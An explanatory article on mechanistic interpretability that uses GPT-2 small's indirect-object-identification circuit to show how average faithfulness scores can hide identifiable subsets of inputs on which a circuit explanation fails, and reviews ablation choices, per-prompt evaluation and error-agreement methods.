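# Mechanistic explanations of neural networks that hold for most inputs but fail on an identifiable subset

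## What a mechanistic hypothesis claims, and for which inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough, so nobody writes down the rules the network follows. Researchers have to work out those rules afterwards, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. The result is usually a mechanistic hypothesis, a claim that certain named internal parts of the network produce a behaviour using a stated algorithm.

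Many mechanistic hypotheses fit most of the inputs that researchers try but fail on some others. The failing inputs often share a property that can be described in one sentence, such as a name that occurs twice in the prompt. How much these failures undermine a hypothesis depends on what it claims, but published explanations tend to combine several claims and only partly state which inputs they cover.

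### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the inside of a transformer in terms that later work on circuits has largely adopted. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), which is the first value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. The stream itself is only a running sum, and all the layers pass information to one another through it.

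Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each position up to the current one a weight, mixes what it reads there according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In symbols, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that training has fixed. Where a head looks ($A$) is therefore separate from what it copies ($W_O W_V$), and a description of a head can be right about one and wrong about the other. The second kind of component, the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network), transforms the stream at each position by itself and moves nothing between positions.

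After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. Because components only add to the stream, a head that favours "Mary" over "John" can shift the difference between their logits by a fixed amount, whatever the other heads do. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the logit difference is a natural unit for measuring a single component's contribution.

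### A task, an algorithm and a circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model belongs to GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how it continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small does it well: over 100,000 sentences it preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. A simple algorithm would be enough:

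1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that carry out these steps. They treated the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The circuit they found contained 26 attention heads in seven classes, four of which perform most of the computation. It used 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

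- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Induction heads produce the same signal by another route. They attend to the token just after the first "John", where an earlier class, the previous-token heads, has left a record of the token before it.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the attention of the name movers away from that name.
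- Name mover heads also act at the end. They attend to names and copy whatever they attend to, which by this stage is mostly "Mary".

The evidence is most direct for the name movers, which on average put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Of the remaining two classes, negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers copy the indirect object only when the regular name movers are disabled.

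An algorithm is a procedure defined over things like names, and a circuit is a set of parts. Different heads could carry out the same three steps, and a list of 26 heads doesn't specify what they compute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure but, as far as the tests could detect, performed the same computation. They therefore define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that which subgraph is found depends on the search method.

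### Changing the parts to see what happens

Researchers test a circuit by ablating components, which means replacing their outputs to delete information. The crudest method sets the output to zero, an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received. Two gentler methods are now standard. Mean ablation replaces the output with an average. Wang and colleagues, for example, replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed information about which name appeared but kept the information that a name was there. Resample ablation uses the output from one other input, such as the same sentence with the names Gary, Nora and Naomi. Both methods delete what varies across the reference sentences and preserve what is constant.

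Activation patching uses the same swap with a deliberately chosen pair of prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, has a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its counterpart from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the information about the landmark. The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the prompt's language and may not affect how it recalls the fact.

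An interchange intervention is mechanically the same operation, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating the two terms as synonyms. They add a comparison in which the researcher makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and checks whether the network's output agrees. In their example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and has to answer True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches, the second does not, and the answer is False. The researcher then replaces the value for "first pair matches" with the value from another input, which starts with square, triangle. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the algorithm's answer changes to True. If the hypothesis correctly identifies the four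 neurons that hold that value, copying their activity from the second input must also change the network's answer to True.

### Three scores and what they average

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or an algorithm matches the full network, and it has no value until somebody picks a metric. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of logit differences. Write $M(x)$ for the logits of the full model on prompt $x$, and $C(x)$ for the logits that remain when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The score is

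$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[C(x)_{\text{correct}} - C(x)_{\text{wrong}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[M(x)_{\text{correct}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}\right]} \times 100$$

This ratio averages over the task's prompts before dividing, so a prompt on which the circuit overshoots can offset one on which it falls short. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, instead computed the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the same IOI circuit scored substantially higher. The ratio also does not detect anything that raises the logits of both names equally.

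The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' predictions across the whole vocabulary. For a single prompt it is $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, where $P$ is the full model's probability for token $t$ and $Q$ is the circuit's. This is an average of the log ratio over tokens, weighted by $P$, which researchers then average over prompts. The divergence is zero only when the predictions match exactly. It improves on the logit ratio in that it does not reward a circuit for outperforming the full model by omitting the negative name movers. However, it also measures many differences unrelated to the task.

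Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Each intervention has a base input, one or more source inputs and a choice of what to swap. The shapes task, with three shapes in four places, has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairings of a base with a source, and 531,441 combinations when both intermediate values are taken from source inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that agrees with the algorithm on all of them. A trained language model has too many combinations to run, so researchers sample them from a distribution they choose, and the score is relative to that distribution. Geiger and colleagues allow that safety may require a perfectly faithful account on some domains of inputs and a looser one elsewhere. Researchers cannot tell whether an explanation meets that requirement from a single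 accuracy figure over a mixed distribution.

### How the IOI circuit did in its first tests

When Wang and colleagues ablated all other attention heads, the remaining 26 kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, a shortfall of 0.46. They left the MLP layers running because those layers were not part of what they were testing.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit redundant parts of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either one is enough, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ to perform similarly after the same set of heads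 $K$ is removed from both. Formally, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit, where $F$ is the average logit difference.

There are too many sets to test them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the gap, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (This figure matches the faithfulness score by coincidence.) These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

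The third test, minimality, checks whether each head makes a difference once some suitable set of others is removed. Every head did, by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some contributed little. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one. Random knockouts showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while the greedy search found knockouts for which both circuits were incomplete to a similar degree. Faithfulness alone therefore could not identify the better circuit. Even that circuit was still far from complete, and Wang and colleagues wrote that it "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

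### Scope, failing subset and remainder

The scope of a hypothesis is the set of inputs for which its proponents claim it holds. Wang and colleagues describe the scope of the IOI hypothesis most plainly in an appendix. They generated their sentences from 15 templates, each with the names in two orders, using a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. They chose only single-token words so that they could align the sentences position by position when computing the averages for ablation. Their experiments directly test only claims about how GPT-2 small completes sentences from these templates, which are much narrower than claims about how it identifies indirect objects.

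Every hypothesis has a scope, because every intervention compares runs on particular prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claim about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts it uses. Even within that distribution, it reveals only what differs between the prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the parts of the model that distinguish the two politicians, but not any part that registers that the answer should be a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

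The choice of ablation method narrows the claim further. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The only information the program uses from one of the transformer's connections is the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, while resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the connection can be left out. Both circuits are correct, but for slightly different tasks. For IOI, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all should use zero ablation, and one who takes that decision for granted should use mean ablation.

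The circuits found by automated search also depend on the choice of inputs. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), existing workflows can combine different mechanisms into one circuit when the dataset contains examples of each. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts greatly changed the circuits from one widely used method.

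A failing subset is a group of the task's inputs that a person can describe without listing each one, and for which the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour wrongly. The remainder is everything the hypothesis leaves unexplained, whether inputs or internal parts. For IOI, the remainder includes the MLP layers and how the S-inhibition heads come to attend where they do. GPT-2 small can still do the task after any single MLP layer except the first is removed. Removing the first makes it favour the wrong name, and removing all the MLP layers after it leaves the model unable to do the task at all.

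Whether a failure belongs to a failing subset depends on which inputs the hypothesis is meant to cover. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked the subject above the indirect object 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an inserted sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding text did not by itself cause the increase. The three-step algorithm gives no answer on the doubled prompts, since step two discards both names, yet the network still ranked "Mary" higher in about three quarters of them. These prompts form a failing subset if the hypothesis covers every sentence that a reader would complete with the indirect object, but they are out of scope if it covers only the 15 templates. Wang and colleagues took the narrower view and described the attention patterns on such prompts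 as beyond their analysis. Later work cited by Makou and colleagues found that the circuit also fails systematically on other harmless inputs.

### Parts that matter, parts that suffice, parts that compute

The claim "These heads implement IOI" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest reading is that the heads matter. To test it, researchers patch activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on a normal one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. If the behaviour breaks, the original activations were necessary. The opposite experiment, denoising, patches normal activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it.

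Corrupting a component and restoring it can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a component works only when both A and B supply it with a signal. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does no harm, so a search for necessary parts will miss both. GPT-2 small is close to this second case because it has backup name movers. The name movers do the copying in the intact model, yet they appear nearly dispensable when removed.

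Sufficiency is also ambiguous, because restoring a component can recover a behaviour even when that component is only part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" forward, and one neuron in the next layer, which detects the combination. Restoring the neuron's normal value is enough to bring "Prize" back, because that value already reflects the head's output. If the neuron had to compute its value from corrupted inputs, "Prize" would not come back. The stronger test, used to get the 87% for IOI, is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives.

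The strongest reading is that the parts compute the stated algorithm. A sufficient circuit could be following some other rule that happens to agree on the prompts at hand. Wang and colleagues found something of the sort at the S-inhibition heads, which turned out to send two signals: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. They patched in outputs from altered sentences where one signal was right and the other wrong, and the resulting logit difference was close to

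$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is a random one. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. With the right name and the wrong position, the model preferred the wrong answer. "Discard any name that occurs more than once" thus describes the effect of step two better than the means, and on the original templates the difference never shows.

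Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence of another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that it is hard to tell whether an identified computation is sufficient for a behaviour or is one of several that produce it together. New inputs also affect the three claims differently. The claim that certain heads matter on the tested prompts can still be true if other heads take over on other prompts. The claim of sufficiency fails on any group of prompts for which the model needs a part the researchers ablated. The claim about the algorithm can be false even when the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference, because the identified heads may be producing the right answer by a different rule.

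## How average scores hide failing inputs, and how to find them

A faithfulness score is usually an average over many prompts, so it can stay high even when the circuit fails on nearly every prompt in a small group. If the group makes up 1% of the prompts, complete failure on it lowers the average agreement between circuit and model by at most one percentage point. When the score is a ratio of logit differences, prompts where the circuit's logit difference is larger than the model's can also offset the failures.

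Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit one prompt at a time and found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, while a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case alongside the average.

A circuit can get an extreme score without having failed, because the ratio becomes enormous when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose that changing the prompt shifts the full model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The circuit scores 2,100%, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this pattern when they studied how GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The worst scores came mostly from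 prompts on which the full model's preference barely moved, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. On one prompt, the ratio's error rose from 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit to about 80 as they added edges, although a larger circuit should fit better. They call this variation "largely benign".

Their argument applies to scores that divide by the model's own effect. The KL divergence does not divide by it, and neither does a count of how often the circuit and the model give the same answer, so these two measures are safer for finding prompts on which a circuit really fails.

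### Reading the worst inputs

The most direct way to find failing inputs is to score many prompts separately and read the ones with the worst scores. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. The first was the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small uses the second, a greater-than circuit, to complete "The war lasted from the year 1789 to 17" with a later year. A small four-layer model uses the third, a docstring circuit, to fill in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

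For each task, they paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they resample-ablated every connection outside the circuit, using the corrupted prompt, and computed the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's on the clean prompt.

The researchers who found these circuits had used corrupted prompts that closely matched the clean ones. For IOI, for example, the two prompts mentioned the same place and object and differed only in the names. In their main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any clean prompt to be paired with any corrupted one. They repeated the measurements with matched pairs in an appendix.

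| Circuit | Corrupted prompts | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model were certain of one name, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about 1 in 6,800.

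Mixing the pairs freely raised every score in the table. The argument for doing this is that the IOI algorithm never uses the place or the object, so scrambling them should do no harm if the explanation is right. That is a fair test of the algorithm, but an average of 5.15 means the circuit does badly on typical pairs. The matched runs are better evidence that a good average can hide a bad tail. The IOI circuit's average there is almost nine times lower, yet its worst pair is 15.5 standard deviations above it, compared with 5.6 in the mixed runs.

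The worst IOI prompts look ordinary. The mixed list begins with "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Tiffany". The circuit's most likely continuation was "them", and its third most likely was "Daniel", which appears only in the corrupted prompt. Of the eight objects in the dataset, only three appear in the ten worst pairs: a kiss in four, a basketball in four and a necklace in two. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sorted all million pairs by object and place, the circuit again did especially badly on romantic objects such as kisses and necklaces. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts and become active when a romantic object appears.

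This evidence is weaker than the phrase "the circuit fails on romantic objects" implies. The ten worst pairs contain only six different clean prompts, and four of the pairs use the same sentence about Justin giving a kiss. One of the objects, a basketball, isn't romantic. The breakdown by object covers only the maximum and the most extreme percentiles, so it shows that prompts about kisses are more likely to produce a terrible score, but not that the circuit fails on most of them. Nobody in the study looked for the dormant components.

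In the matched runs, the circuit made a different kind of mistake. It repeated the subject in all ten of the worst pairs the study lists. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and "Jacob gave a necklace to" someone. GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with great confidence. Seven of the ten pairs involve kisses or necklaces, but all ten use the template "had a lot of fun at", so the wording may matter as much as the object. This is more plausible because Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates.

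For the docstring circuit, the worst pairs were alike mostly in their corrupted prompts. Seven of the ten used the same corrupted function, which has a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file" although the word was absent from the clean prompt. Signals from outside the circuit can therefore override its answer. This is evidence against the claim that the circuit suffices, but it doesn't identify a group of clean prompts on which the hypothesis fails. With matched pairs, the circuit instead tended to repeat a parameter that the documentation had already covered. For this task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not confirm any pattern statistically.

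The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, its most likely answer matched the full model's. Eight of those pairs began from 1694 and the other two from 1788. A plausible reason is that very few two-digit endings are higher than 94, while the corrupted prompts all end in 01 and allow almost any ending. This would put the two sets of predictions as far apart as they can be. It doesn't explain the matched runs, where the ten worst prompts began from years ending in 20 or 80, but the largest divergence there was only 0.60.

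### How many samples a percentile needs

A researcher who reads the worst of a thousand scores also needs to know how bad the unsampled ones might be. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a result that answers this for percentiles. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence, and let $n$ be the number of independent samples. Sort the samples from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. Call its value $\hat{x}_p$. Then

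$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k; n, p)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$.

In one row of their table, $p = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.005$, the required confidence is 95%, and 1,049 samples are enough. The position works out to 1,044, so the researcher takes the sixth-highest score. That score falls below the true 99th percentile only if five or fewer samples come from the worst 1% of the distribution. On average about ten do, and the chance of five or fewer is just under 5%. The argument holds for any shape of distribution and any number of possible prompts. A cruder formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would require 59,915 samples.

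The result requires independent samples. The million pairs in the main experiment reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as only 1,000 samples, which gives 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin. The matched runs used a million independently drawn pairs, which gives practically 100% confidence.

A bound on the 99th percentile leaves the worst 1% of inputs unbounded, so a group that makes up less than 1% of inputs can fail completely without affecting the bound. Bounding a higher percentile requires more samples. The 99.9th percentile takes 31,236 samples at a confidence of 99.9% and a margin of 0.0005. However many samples are drawn, they can't test prompts that the templates never produce, such as those in which both names occur twice.

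### Splitting prompts by whether the model is right

The IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong are one such group. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They divided the prompts in advance by whether the model answered correctly and scored circuits on each part separately, rather than searching the tail for a pattern.

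Their measure uses a fixed list of candidate answers for each prompt, which for IOI contains just the two names. Let $y$ be the correct answer, $\hat{y}_M$ the candidate to which the full model gives the highest logit, and $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's choice. Correct agreement and error agreement are then

$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \ne y)$$

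The circuit scores on $A_{\text{err}}$ only when it gives the same wrong answer as the model. A correct answer or a different wrong answer lowers the score.

Under mean ablation, the 26-head IOI circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right and on 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Overall agreement on the 100,000 prompts is therefore

$$0.99116 \times 99.5\% + 0.00884 \times 15.2\% \approx 98.8\%$$

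The total would have been 98.6% if the circuit had reproduced none of the model's errors and 99.5% if it had reproduced all of them, a difference of less than one point. Of the roughly 1,250 prompts on which the circuit and model disagree, about 750 are among the 884 errors.

Tossing a coin to choose between the two candidate names would reproduce about half of GPT-2 small's errors. The circuit reproduces far fewer because it usually gives the correct name where the model gives the wrong one. Its higher accuracy on those prompts makes it a worse account of what the model does.

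Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits from three automated search methods. ACDC checks connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. All three selected connections to match the full model's predictions, with no reward for the correct answer. On IOI under mean ablation, the resulting circuits still kept 97.3% to 99.1% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

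| Task | Circuit | Ablation | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 26 heads, found by hand | mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI | 26 heads, found by hand | resample | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI | EAP-IG | mean | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI | EAP-IG | resample | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Docstring | 8 heads, found by hand | mean | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring | 8 heads, found by hand | resample | 47.2% | 38.9% |
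| Docstring | EAP-IG | mean | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Docstring | EAP-IG | resample | 66.3% | 66.3% |

The two columns need to be read together. For the hand-found docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation narrows the gap from 41 points to 8, but almost entirely because the circuit gets fewer answers right. The EAP-IG docstring circuit has no such gap, so poor error agreement isn't inevitable, but it disagrees with the model on about a third of all prompts.

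The rarity of errors can at most partly explain the IOI results, where only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to search for circuits were errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits for subtraction and multiple-choice science questions on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public collection of tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. Even though Google's Gemma-2 2B gets 38.4% of the harder science questions in the search data wrong, a circuit containing 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices on the test questions and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

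Giving errors more weight during the search raises agreement on errors but lowers agreement on correct answers. When errors made up half of the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. In a natural mix of prompts, this loses about thirty correct matches for each error match gained.

The method also has nothing to measure when a model makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out the greater-than task, for which earlier work had reported that GPT-2 small's top answer was always correct.

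### Are the errors just close calls?

Low error agreement could reflect the fragility of close decisions rather than a particular problem the circuit has with errors. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers have almost equal logits, and any circuit differs from the full model by enough to flip some of these close decisions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct prompt that had nearly the same logit difference between the model's top two candidates, to within 0.1. They found partners for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. On these pairs, the hand-found circuit under mean ablation kept 94.9% of the model's correct choices but reproduced only 14.8% of its errors, so the objection fails for this circuit. The objection is stronger for the EAP-IG circuit under resample ablation, where matching cut the gap between these two rates from 46.4 points to 21.6.

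On the benchmark, the objection sometimes explains the whole gap between agreement on correct choices and agreement on errors. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B kept 80.0% of all correct choices but only 46.7% of the matched ones, which is below its error agreement of 54.9%. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching in circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges. For subtraction, matching left only 20 of 56 errors, too few to be informative. Researchers should therefore compare errors with matched correct choices before treating low error agreement as evidence of a missing mechanism.

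### Restoring the missing heads

If a circuit misses errors because researchers left out the parts that cause them, putting those parts back should bring the errors back too. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the hand-found IOI circuit, which they call $C_0$. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each of which restores the output of one attention head at one kind of position, such as the final token or the first mention of the subject. Gradients gave them a shortlist at each step, and they then ran the promising additions in full and chose among them by the score

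$$J(C) = A_{\text{err}}(C) - 8\big[A_{\text{ok}}(C_0) - A_{\text{ok}}(C) - 0.005\big]_+ - \lambda P_{\text{added}}(C)$$

The first term rewards error agreement. The bracket counts only when it is positive, so it penalizes a circuit whose correct agreement has dropped by more than half a percentage point. $P_{\text{added}}$ is the average number of extra head outputs per prompt, and the small constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each.

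The search made 63 additions to the original 26 head positions. Zhang and colleagues then fixed the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, or from 32 errors to 169. Correct agreement fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 prompts. Overall agreement improved by only 31 prompts, or 0.12 points, so someone watching that figure alone would hardly have noticed the repair. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, which exceeded the half-point limit.

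Any 63 additions might have raised the score, so Zhang and colleagues also built random extensions with the same structure. These scored between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Additions chosen without knowledge of the mechanism can therefore more than double the original score, but none of the random extensions came close to 75.1%.

Another possibility was that $C_0$ simply favours the correct name too strongly, in which case adding a constant to the subject's logit should repair it. Zhang and colleagues tuned such a constant to do as much harm as their extension on prompts the model gets right, and it reproduced 20.4% of the errors. The added heads therefore supply information about which prompts the model gets wrong, beyond a general shift towards the wrong name. The control matters because another of their methods failed it. That method took the replacement values for ablated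 parts from prompts the model gets wrong. It also raised error agreement, but shifting the subject's logit did at least as well.

The extension also helped under resample ablation, which was not used to choose it. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose from 91.4% to 97.7%.

### Two influences that the circuit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues traced how the extension had recovered its 137 additional errors. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. They found that the omitted heads affected both the query and the keys.

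One influence comes from the object and acts on the queries. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and "Courtney gave a bone to" someone. GPT-2 small wrongly answers "Courtney", while $C_0$ answers "Sara". Restoring the heads that $C_0$ omits lets information about the object change what the S-inhibition heads pick up from the second mention of the subject. Their altered output changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers copy the subject. $C_0$ gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts when Zhang and colleagues inserted only this altered S-inhibition output.

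They tested the object's role by replacing what the added heads read at its position with what they read there when the prompt's object was a snack. They left everything else unchanged, including where the heads attended. This corrected the answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition outputs at their earlier values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's effect therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, though a substantial part takes other routes.

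The other influence acts on the keys. Five heads in the first layer process the correct name where it appears, and the MLP layers transform the result further, which changes the keys that the name movers later match. The ordinary name movers then retrieve less from the correct name, and the negative name movers, which lower its logit, retrieve more. Inserting the altered keys only at the correct name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while inserting them at any other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either intervention alone reproduces the error on at least 18 of the prompts.

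The three-step IOI algorithm includes neither influence. The object also featured in the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, but there GPT-2 small was right and the circuit repeated the subject, the reverse of what happened here. If the same omitted heads cause both kinds of failure, information about the object must help the model on some prompts and mislead it on others. Neither team tested this, and Zhang and colleagues did not establish why a bone has a different effect from a snack. Their repair also left 56 of the 225 errors unexplained, and the repaired circuit has more than three times as many head positions as the original.

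### Statistical tests of whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, took a different approach and asked what would have to be true of a perfect circuit. They turned the answer into three tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
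- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to it.

They applied the tests to the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits and to an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, for instance by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". None of the four passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. Only the induction circuit passed the independence test, and only the induction and docstring circuits passed the minimality test. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth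 of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

The greater-than result and the circuit's mild worst cases would be consistent if the circuit does slightly worse than the model on almost every prompt but never fails badly. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse and ignores by how much. A circuit that did better than the model as often as it did worse on 99% of prompts, and failed disastrously on the other 1%, would pass, so the test can't replace reading the worst inputs.

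A circuit that fails strict tests can still have value. Shi and colleagues compared published circuits with random ones and found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They concluded that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from arbitrary.

### Scores that change with the ablation method

All of these scores also depend on what the researcher puts in place of the ablated parts. The original 87% for IOI came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, at every position except those specified by the circuit. Miller and colleagues varied each of these choices. When they ablated individual edges and kept the specified positions, scores were much higher, with a median well above 100%. This is awkward because this version best represents the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who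 described their circuit in terms of edges and positions. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, or ignored the specified positions, and some combinations scored below 0%. Using more sentences to compute the averages raised the scores.

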